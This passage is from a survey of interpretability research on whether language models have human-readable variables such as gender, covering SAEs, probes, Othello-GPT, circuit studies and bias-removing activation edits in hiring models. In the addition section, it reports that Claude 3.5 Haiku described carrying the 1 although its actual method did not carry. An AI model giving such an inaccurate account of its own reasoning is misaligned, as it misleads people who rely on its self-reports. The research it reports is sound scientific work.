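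A related objection concerns later training. If the model learned a new attribute for every animal, such as its name's Scrabble score, older circuits would still detect the old combination of attributes, while new ones would detect a combination that includes the score. Without a separate label for "elephant", the old and new circuits would share no elephant variable.

Defenders reply that the model can still represent a small elephant to some extent by adding the "small" direction to the "elephant" direction, and the circuit for facts about elephants will still respond. Calling the attributes basic also doesn't make the model easier to understand. Researchers can describe any network in terms of its individual neurons, but they look for other directions because circuits often use those instead. Later training can shift a concept's direction in any model, including one with separate labels.

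The defenders also say the example doesn't depend on the missing labels. Even if the animals had fifty more dimensions, with random values that identified each animal, a dictionary of animals would still make the attribute circuits look complicated, and a dictionary of attributes would still make the animal circuits look complicated.

This model uses both elephants and sizes if "use" means that a circuit reads the variable. But if it means that a researcher can change one and keep the other, the objection is correct, because the model can't vary them independently. The thought experiment shows that such a model is possible, not that real models work this way.

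*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) studied a related question in four real models. It asked them, for example, whether corgis are "daxable", a made-up property, given that dogs are. The models usually extended the property to members of the category and not to other things, but similarity also affected their answers. For example, a bee isn't a bird, but it is much more similar to one than a cabinet is. Using DAS, the paper found that the subspaces behind these answers reflect both category membership and similarity. We might expect this if a model represents animals through their attributes, but it doesn't show that separate circuits read category membership and similarity.

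### Finding the circuit first

If different circuits can read the same activation in different ways, it makes sense to find the circuits first and then check what they read. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into simple parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

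where each part reads the activation along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. Training favours parts that the model needs on only a few inputs and that researchers can otherwise switch off in any combination.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found two main pathways behind this prediction. One starts at the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The other carries what they describe as femaleness from "princess" through an MLP in the first layer and attention in the last. One part of the MLP responds to women's names and other words about women, but also to unrelated text, including some scientific text. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the last part of this pathway, the model's top prediction changed from "her" to "his".

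Six parts were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, and they also worked for "The lady lost". But they are far from a full explanation, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversarial search chose how strongly to switch off each of the other parts. With a larger set of 150 parts, the probability was 0.443 in this test. The extra parts seem to be needed partly to suppress other answers.

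Most of the parts that mattered for the princess prompt also mattered for "The prince lost", but the ones that carry femaleness did not. The parts that carried information from "prince" were active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six main parts from the prince prompt, the model answered "his". They suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless something in the text points to a woman.

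This is the clearest evidence here that a model computes something like gender before choosing a pronoun, though it comes from one pair of prompts in a very small model. It also changes what researchers should expect when they erase gender from a model. If the model represents male and female as two equal values, erasing gender should leave "his" and "her" about equally likely. But if it represents only femaleness, erasing that gives "his", and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the edit had added "male".

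## Whether a model's own features match human attributes

The small model that completed "The princess lost" seemed to have a variable for femaleness but none for maleness. People who label words "male" or "female" wouldn't have chosen that variable, although it serves much of the same purpose as their labels. Other human-defined attributes may also differ from the variables a model uses, and researchers can only find out by looking for those variables without choosing labels first.

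Apollo Research distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Methods that use only activations, including most sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tend to find the features that describe those activations most concisely, whether or not the model computes with them. This makes it hard to tell whether the model's own features match human attributes.

### A pattern the model ignores

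Suppose a network takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and adds them. In all of its data $y = x^2$, so every input lies on a curve, and a researcher could describe each activation with a single number, its position along the curve. But the network doesn't use the curve. Given $x = 1$ and $y = 4$, which never occur together in the data, it still outputs 5. Apollo Research gives a more general version, with a more complicated curve and any function of the two inputs. Text also contains far more regularities than a model of limited size can learn to use, and many of the unused ones still show up in its activations.

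Several commenters on the post suggested intervening on a feature to see whether the output changes, but that test would mislead researchers in this example. Moving the activation along the curve from $x = 1$ to $x = 2$ also moves $y$ from 1 to 4, so the output rises from 2 to 6, just as someone who believed in the curve would predict. One commenter acknowledged that changing something the model hasn't learned can also change things it has learned. To expose the mistake, a researcher has to leave the curve, for example by changing $y$ while keeping $x$ fixed.

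In a model that links each name directly to a pronoun, gender could work like the curve. Replacing Mary's activation with John's moves it along the curve, so the pronoun changes as expected. Changing only Mary's gender, as in the isolation test, would move the activation off the curve.

The commenters also proposed two controls, training the same probe on random labels and searching for the feature in a network with random weights. A stricter version of the second control gives each random weight matrix the same eigenvalues as the trained one, so that the search doesn't fail just because the activations are too small. The authors replied that interventions provide some evidence, but can't distinguish a true model feature from a direction that happens to lie close to one.

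Another of Apollo Research's examples shows what information is missing. A layer of ten neurons approximates $x^2$, and the next layer reads the result along one direction $w$:

$$\text{output} = w \cdot a \approx x^2$$

Here $a$ is the vector of ten neuron activations. The other nine directions have no effect on the output, but the activations alone don't distinguish $w$ from them. One commenter tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The second component came fairly close to $x^2$, but this didn't help much in understanding the network. Another commenter pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to $a$ is $w$, so analysing gradients recovers the right direction. The gradient contains information about what the next layer does with the activations.

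### Two variables or four

A method may find something the model uses but divide it up differently from the model. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles with two variables, colour and shape, which its later layers use separately. An SAE with four dictionary entries will learn one entry for each combination, because then only one entry is active at a time.

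The SAE's training objective shows why. Let the activation for a red square be $h = c + s$, where $c$ is the direction for red and $s$ the direction for square, at right angles and both of length 1. Two dictionaries can rebuild it exactly:

| Dictionary | Active entries | Sparsity penalty $\lVert z \rVert_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, square, circle | red = 1, square = 1 | 2 |
| The four combinations | red square = $\sqrt 2$ | 1.41 |

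Since the reconstruction error is zero in both cases, training favours the combinations. If we replace colour with gender and shape with profession, the SAE learns entries for female nurses, male nurses, female surgeons and male surgeons. It has no entry for gender, even though the model's later layers use gender. A linear probe trained on gender labels would find the right direction. But it would find the same direction if the later layers used the four combinations instead, so the probe doesn't show which variables the model uses either.

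The preference for combinations reverses when many things are active at once. If $k$ colours and $k$ shapes are present, describing them separately takes $2k$ active entries and describing all the pairs takes $k^2$. With three of each, that is 6 entries against 9, so an SAE would learn colours and shapes separately. This result doesn't depend on how the model uses them, and the model could still use the pairs because they made its later computations easier.

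One commenter thought the choice hardly matters, because a researcher who wants the effect of "red" can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". One of the post's authors answered that the same argument would justify describing a model neuron by neuron, since neurons describe the activations perfectly, unlike SAEs, and every linear feature is a combination of neurons. The commenter replied that "red square" at least lets a person see which concepts the model represents, whereas a list of neuron values doesn't. That seems right if the aim is to learn what a model distinguishes. But if the aim is to predict what happens when someone edits gender alone, it matters whether the model has a gender variable to edit.

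Another commenter said that the post gave no conclusive argument against studying activations first and connecting them into circuits later. The authors agreed, and said this was why they wrote "may be doomed" in the title.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

A clear case of people choosing the wrong variable comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "A4". The training data did not include the board or the rules.

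After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't just memorised games. When Li and colleagues trained the model without any games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Linear probes trained on Othello-GPT's activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty did poorly. They were wrong on at least 20% of squares, compared with about 27% for a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7%, and editing the activations according to this probe changed the model's moves to ones that were legal on the edited board. These results suggested that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

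Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. They relabelled the discs according to whose turn it was, as "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent. The best accuracy of each probe across the layers was:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
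| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The reason is a little algebra. For an occupied square, let $m$ be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then the colour, with black as +1, is the product

$$c = m\,t$$

Black discs have $(m,t) = (1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and white discs have $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. If all four are equally common, the average is $(0,0)$ for both colours. As the proof about erasure showed, logistic regression can't learn to tell the colours apart when their averages are equal, but it can still learn which squares are empty. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised those and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right 76% of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved.

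The new labels also gave Nanda and colleagues a simpler way to edit the model's internal board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a single vector to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The average was 2.72 errors without an edit, 0.10 with the new edits, and 0.12 with the earlier edits, which were based on the nonlinear black-and-white probe.

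Setting an attribute to a new value worked almost equally well with either set of labels because, at any given move, turning a white disc black is the same edit as turning "yours" into "mine" (or the reverse, depending on whose turn it is). A successful edit at one move therefore doesn't show which description the model uses. Comparing moves does, because the vector that makes a disc "mine" stays the same while the vector that makes it black reverses every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the player's own moves or only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" labels.

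A linear probe for an attribute can fail even when the model stores the relevant information linearly, because the model may use a variable that people didn't think to label. For example, a model reading a story might track whether each person has the same gender as the person mentioned before. A linear probe for "female" could then fail, although the model handles gender correctly. A nonlinear probe's success doesn't show that the model itself computes the researcher's attribute, since the probe may be combining two of the model's variables to get it.

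The "mine" and "yours" features didn't fully explain how Othello-GPT computes its moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has simpler methods for nearly full boards, although editing its internal board still changed its moves in those positions. They also found a linear signal for which discs had just been flipped. Subtracting this signal for one disc made the model's moves better match the board without that flip, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the change.

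Later work broadly supports the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and again found evidence of the board layout. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe could read the board even from a one-layer model, though this alone doesn't show that the model uses the board to choose its moves.

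### A gender feature that misses Sue

Researchers had to guess Othello-GPT's variable to find it. SAEs are supposed to avoid this guesswork, but how they divide concepts depends on the SAE as well as on the model. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe two such effects, feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, a larger SAE may have separate features for algebra and geometry in place of one for mathematics. Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature appears to remain, but it does not activate in certain cases because a more specific feature covers them instead.

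The pressure towards sparsity causes this too. Suppose the activation for "Sue" is the sum of a "female" direction and a direction specific to Sue. The SAE could activate an entry for each, but since Sue is always female, it could also build "female" into the Sue entry and activate only that one. This gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active entry. Unlike the general variables in the coloured-shapes example, "female" still has its own entry, but that entry can stay at zero for some female names, such as "Sue".

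Researchers found this pattern in a small language model. An SAE with 300 entries had a feature that was active on women's names, "she", "her" and "girl", and on some rarer words such as "aunt", "queen", "pink" and "doll". An SAE with 1,000 entries had a feature that looked almost identical, but this SAE also had separate features for "Sue" and "Lily", which had absorbed those names.

Someone who studied only the "female" feature in the larger dictionary might conclude that the model treats Sue differently from Mary. Switching the feature off would change how the model handles Mary but not Sue, even if the model uses one gender variable for both. The feature's failure to activate on some names is easy to miss because researchers usually name SAE features by looking at the texts that activate them most, and those names don't appear there.

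Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent absorption by training nested dictionaries of different sizes. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations by itself, so it needs general features that work for every name. The larger ones can then add details. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this reduced absorption in Gemma-2-2B and in a model trained on simple children's stories, but made reconstruction slightly worse.

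*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a separate problem with the small dictionaries. When an SAE has too few entries for all the features, it hedges by mixing correlated features together. For example, the entry for "female" might also partly represent "nurse". Hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower, so Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Adjusting the weight of each nested dictionary in training improves the balance, but both problems remain.

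### Readable features in a random network

People often judge SAEs by how easy their features are to explain. A language model reads texts in which a feature is active, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict where else the feature is active. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to untrained copies with random weights.

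In many settings, especially with the larger models, SAE features from the random copies scored about as high as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave each input word a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test could detect meaningless features.

A random network can do this well because it still receives real words. Language is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve enough of that structure for an SAE to recover it. The random copies' features were mostly active on one or a few specific tokens in every layer, while the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

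A readable feature that is active on the word "she" is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about gender. A feature that is active on "aunt", "queen" and a wide range of women's names is harder to get from a random network, but showing that later layers use it would still require an intervention. The result shows only that a high average readability score can't establish that SAE features from a trained model are the model's own, not that those features are meaningless.

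Interventions on SAE features have problems too. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced basic results on finding and steering SAE features in Llama 3.1. But they found that steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and they had difficulty telling apart features with similar themes.

### Removing gender without gender labels

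Despite these problems, people can sometimes recognise an attribute among a model's SAE features and use it to change the model's behaviour. This is the best argument that features are human-readable directions, and one of the strongest examples involves gender. *Sparse Feature Circuits* trained classifiers to distinguish professors from nurses based on short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers could succeed by learning either profession or gender.

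The researchers built one classifier on Pythia-70M and another on Gemma-2-2B, and found the SAE features that contributed most to their answers, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. A person looked at where each feature was active and what it promoted, and judged whether it was relevant to someone's profession. This person judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language, and the researchers set these to zero.

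The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on this measure.

| Edit | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
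| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| None, but trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

The retraining in the fourth row used the original data, in which all the professors were male and all the nurses were female. With the features removed, the classifiers learned profession from this data almost as well as from balanced data.

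The random features are a weak control, because most of them probably had little effect on the classifier. But the match with profession rose as the match with gender fell, and general damage would have lowered both. The classifiers had relied on gender, and a person could see this without gender labels. Removing neurons worked much less well. Even when the researchers used balanced data to choose the neurons with the most influence on gender, removing them still left the Pythia classifier's answers matching gender 73.2% of the time.

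The edit doesn't show that these models have a single gender variable. It removed dozens of features, which might each detect a different name or pronoun, and the instruction was to remove everything irrelevant to profession. The features were also part of a classifier that the researchers trained to separate two groups, so the language model may not use them in the same way to predict ordinary text.

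*Micro-experiment*, an informal online post, examined Gemma-2-2B's ordinary predictions on just two prompts, "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". Among the features with the largest effects, gender features supplied 73.8% of the activation behind "woman" but only 28.8% of that behind "man". Steering slightly against the female features changed the answer from "woman" to "man", but steering much harder against the male features didn't produce a female word.

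This fits the idea that the model defaults to male and needs a signal to predict female, as the small model seemed to do with "The princess lost". But the post's author wasn't sure that the percentages were the best measure, and two prompts are very little evidence. The author's quick checks in German, French and Spanish are weaker still, because readers pointed out that the grammar of some sentences revealed the gender. If the pattern holds, "female" would be a better name for the variable than "gender".

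### Adding without carrying

Researchers can follow a model's computation in an arithmetic example, but it uses variables they would probably not have chosen. At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Someone looking for this method in a model would start with a variable for the carried digit.

Lindsey and colleagues found a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path combines features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to produce an estimate near 92. Another path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up the last digit of the sum, which is 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the right answer without carrying. When the researchers asked it how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1.

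The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a list of scientific references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. The swap shows that the model uses the variable in more than one kind of text.

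A researcher who started by looking for carrying might have missed all of this or, worse, found a carry variable anyway. In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers used a flexible linear map to control an apparent carry variable that the model hardly needed for its sums. That model may add differently from the one above, but the result shows the risk of searching only for the steps people would take.

The addition variables are easy to describe once found. The same study also has examples of variables people would have chosen. In the prompt about the state containing Dallas, replacing the features for Texas with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. It is reasonable to expect human-readable directions in such cases, since models learn from text in which people constantly distinguish states, professions and genders. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying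 insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so we can't estimate from their examples what share of a model's variables people would recognise.

### Knowledge without a direction

Some sceptics accept that models represent many things as directions. But they doubt that everything a model has learned has its own feature, or that a large enough list of readable features would describe the whole computation.

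A chess program may make only legal knight moves without storing the rule that knights move in an L shape. Various circuits, each handling certain positions, could together produce those moves. A program may also choose one move over another because of a search two hundred moves ahead, and store the choice without storing the reason anywhere a researcher could read it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called knowledge of this kind tacit.

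The argument behind this is that a system must at some point respond in the right way without consulting another explicit representation. If a player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board, some process still has to use the picture to choose the move. If that process requires another representation, something has to use that one too, and so on.

Gender is only tacit in a model that links each name directly to a pronoun. The model produces "she" for Mary, Anna and Fatima, as a model with a gender variable would, but none of its features represents gender. The two models would differ on a name that has no link to a pronoun. If other words in the text make clear that the person is a woman, the model with a gender variable could use them to produce "she", while the model with only name-pronoun links could not.

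One interpretability researcher who made this objection while working on SAEs later concluded that they should have stated it more confidently, and that the strong idea is simply wrong. On this view, SAEs are still useful for exploring a model and describing it approximately, but researchers shouldn't expect them to find its true variables. The objection leaves open how much of a real model's knowledge is tacit. The chess examples show that tacit knowledge is possible, but the evidence from Othello and "The princess lost" shows that models explicitly compute some things they could have handled case by case.

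### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that models and people have different concepts, and that even concepts which look alike will differ on closer inspection. They therefore want researchers to invent new words. For example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and people called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment$_M$, with the M for "machine", as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably isn't quite what people mean by sentiment.

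Their best example also comes from chess, where earlier researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. A search for only known ideas, such as king safety, would have missed them. Freeborn (2026) reaches a related view from philosophy in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He argues that neural networks often capture real regularities, but in variables that don't match the subject's natural ones.

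Hewitt and colleagues also tested a way to make new words by adding a word to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma model and training only that word's vector. Two of their three words conveyed a human concept to the model. One made it give long answers when asked, which it had otherwise failed to do. The other made its answers more varied. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. With the new word, it needed far fewer guesses.

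The researchers trained the third word on the difference between the answers Gemma itself scored highest and lowest. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave answers that scored an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. In one case, the request for a bad tiramisu recipe made Gemma refuse to give a recipe at all, apparently because refusals were among the answers it scored lowest, which a person might not have guessed from the word "good".

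One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe any new concept at length. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible, but compare it to talking about houses without the word "house". Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once models surpass people, because they will be able to do things that we don't know how to do.

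The warning about familiar labels applies to gender, although the experiments are small and a new word doesn't explain the concept it names. The SAE feature that was active on "she", "aunt", "pink" and "doll" overlaps with "female", and a researcher using a list of women's names would probably have labeled it that way. Calling it female$_M$ would leave open whether the model groups these words by gender or by the kind of story they appear in. Researchers could test this by changing the feature's value in a sentence about a pink house and seeing whether anything other than a pronoun changes.

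## What this means for research that starts from chosen attributes

A model's variables may not match any attribute that people would think to label, so it might seem better not to choose attributes in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes both approaches. Concept-based interpretability starts from a concept, such as gender, and looks for parts of the network that correspond to it. Reverse engineering takes the network apart, then works out what each part does. Most research on gender in language models is concept-based.

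### Objections to choosing first

A probe for gender needs labelled examples. Collecting them can take a lot of work, although language models can now write them for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Researchers can only label concepts that they can define precisely, so a person still has to decide whether "Andrea" counts as a woman's name and what to do with "they".

The training examples also determine what the probe learns. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, gives the example of a feature that seems to represent honesty. If the honest texts in the dataset are also more formal, "formality" describes the feature equally well. Researchers can break such a correlation by adding examples that go against it, such as male nurses and female surgeons for a gender probe. This only works for correlations they have thought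 of, so Sharkey and colleagues also recommend testing probes on data that differs from the training data.

Even a probe for the right concept may detect information that the model doesn't use. Sharkey and colleagues therefore say that probes should only suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening on the model. These tests are imperfect, because erasing an attribute can damage other information and a patch can create the effect it was meant to find. Researchers can also build chosen attributes into a new model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of chosen concepts and then computes its answer from them, which makes the concepts more likely to affect the answer but doesn't help researchers understand a model that already exists.

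Researchers who look only for known concepts will miss unexpected ones, and there is no good answer to this objection. Image models can recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which nobody would have trained a probe to detect. A small transformer learned to use Fourier transforms for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Researchers understood this only after the model was trained.

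Reverse engineering reduces this problem but still involves some human choices. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers looking for circuits usually start by defining a task, such as completing a sentence with a pronoun, and that this task is a human concept. A circuit that the model uses for both pronouns and something else will then look like it is only for pronouns.

### Labels work well for known concepts

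The case for starting from attributes is mainly practical. If researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, methods that use labels usually do at least as well as SAEs, which are trained without labels.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared ordinary probes with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The ordinary probes used activations from Gemma-2-9B directly. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two labels.

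A researcher with several kinds of probe would try them all and keep the one that does best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved scores on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

The researchers had expected SAEs to help most when the data was poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one label much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half the examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

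They also changed the test examples for eight tasks, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than ordinary probes on the altered examples. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight SAE features, one of which responded to scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUC on the altered texts by 0.024.

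Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from existing descriptions of SAE features, and gave the supervised methods 144 examples per concept. For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while also bringing in the concept. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on the concept ($c$), the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

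$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. If any score is 0, the answer gets 0, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning, which changes the model's weights. One of the best methods for detection was to use the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. SAEs did worse than this method at both steering and detection, even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE features.

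Those descriptions may have been part of the problem. A language model had written them, and a useful feature with a wrong description will fail the test. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used human labels instead. These came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen looked for SAE features that were often active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, and they also filtered for features likely to affect the output. With the 50 best matches, SAE steering came close to the published score for LoRA, a common finetuning method, but was worse than prompting.

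The comparison favors SAEs because it covers only concepts for which the dictionary contained a good feature. Also, the improvement came from adding human labels, so it is weak evidence against starting from known concepts.

None of these scores measures whether the model uses the concept on its own. Prompting was the most effective way to steer the model, but it gives no information about the activations. The results show that labels are useful for finding and controlling known concepts.

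### Looking for concepts nobody listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that these benchmarks test SAEs on the wrong task. An SAE adds little when the concept is known, because its features contain at most the information already in the activations. It is more useful when researchers want a list of concepts to investigate. One study they cite used an SAE to compare two sizes of the language model OLMo2 and found a difference that few people would have thought to test for. The larger model was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

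The same approach could improve checks on hiring software. Auditors usually change a candidate's race or gender and see whether the decision changes, so they find only the kinds of bias they test for. An SAE could suggest other things in a résumé that correlate with rejection, such as an employment gap. The auditors could then add or remove the gap and see whether the decision changes. Peng and colleagues note that this second step catches many of the SAE's mistakes, whereas an unreliable feature directly harms detection or steering.

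The division between known and unknown concepts isn't strict. People have recognised gender features in an SAE's dictionary and removed them to make a classifier less biased, without using any gender labels. A concept found with an SAE also may not be one of the model's variables. In one of the main successes Peng and colleagues describe, researchers trained an SAE on numerical summaries of news headlines to find what predicts readers' engagement. Its features describe the headlines. The same method could be applied to résumés to find what predicts a model's decisions, without looking inside that model.

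### Monitoring

Suppose a company deletes names and pronouns from résumés before a model screens them, and wants a warning if a résumé still reveals the applicant's gender. A probe is enough for this, even if the model never uses gender, because the company only wants to know what the résumé reveals.

The probe has to work on the résumés the company receives. Probes that identified users' attributes almost perfectly from artificial prompts have done much worse on real conversations, and a probe trained on names may miss cues such as women's colleges or parental leave. The company should also check whether a simple text-only classifier does equally well. If so, the company doesn't need the model's activations.

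Rare events make the requirement stricter. If 20 of every 1,000 résumés reveal gender, a probe that flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will give 19 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Most of its warnings would be wrong even though its AUC could be excellent.

Some researchers think interpretability tools should be judged only by this kind of practical performance. Joshi and colleagues reply that a good test score doesn't show which of several signals the tool relied on, so we can't use it to predict when the tool will stop working. That is a fair point about résumés unlike those in the test, but not every monitor needs a causal explanation. A company can also keep labelling a sample of new résumés and retrain the probe when its accuracy falls.

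### Reducing bias

To reduce bias by editing activations, researchers need a direction that affects the decision and that they can change without harming the model's other abilities. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on hiring. They took real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

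The models showed almost no bias with simple prompts, but they did when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture. With these details, Mistral's interview rate was 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for White ones, up from 2 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading models at the time, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from the description of Meta made little difference.

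The researchers then edited the activations of four open models. They took the directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial scenarios, about subjects such as hiring and credit. For each attribute they computed the average activations $r_+$ and $r_-$ of the two groups, divided the difference by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each entry, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$u \propto \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma}, \qquad b = \frac{u \cdot r_+ + u \cdot r_-}{2}$$

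Here $b$ is the midpoint between the groups along $u$. At every layer and text position, they moved the activation $h$ to this midpoint for both attributes:

$$h \leftarrow h - \sum_{d} (u_d \cdot h - b_d)\, u_d$$

where $d$ stands for race or gender. For example, if the two groups average 6 and 4 along the race direction, the edit gives everyone a 5. Setting everyone to 0 would produce a value far from both groups. In early tests, that simpler edit stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

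After the edit, the gaps in interview rates were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Most models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, were used to indicate that a candidate was Black, and Georgetown and Emory that a candidate was White. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the same edit removed most of this gap. Because the directions came from scenarios that didn't involve these colleges, this result is what we would expect if names and colleges set a shared race variable. But colleges also signal region and prestige, and an edit to two directions at every layer may remove more than race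 and gender.

Race or gender can still be readable after the edit, because dividing by $\sigma$ usually turns $u$ away from the difference between the averages, leaving part of that difference in place. If the averages differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are (1, 2), the edit acts along (2, 0.5) and leaves a difference of about (−0.12, 0.47), which a new linear probe could detect. The remaining difference matters little for fair hiring as long as the decisions no longer depend on it.

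Isolation matters more, because an edit that made the model ignore qualifications would also close the gap between groups. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. This is reassuring, but the average can stay the same while the model accepts different people. A stricter test would compare the decisions on each résumé before and after the edit and check that better-qualified candidates still do better.

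Other attempts have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks cite a study that used DAS to remove a race subspace from two smaller models. The edit reduced bias by about half and generalised poorly to prompts worded differently. This shows that a direction found by its effect on the output isn't always reliable to edit. It doesn't show that a difference of averages is the better method, because the models and tasks differ.

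### Matching the claim to the evidence

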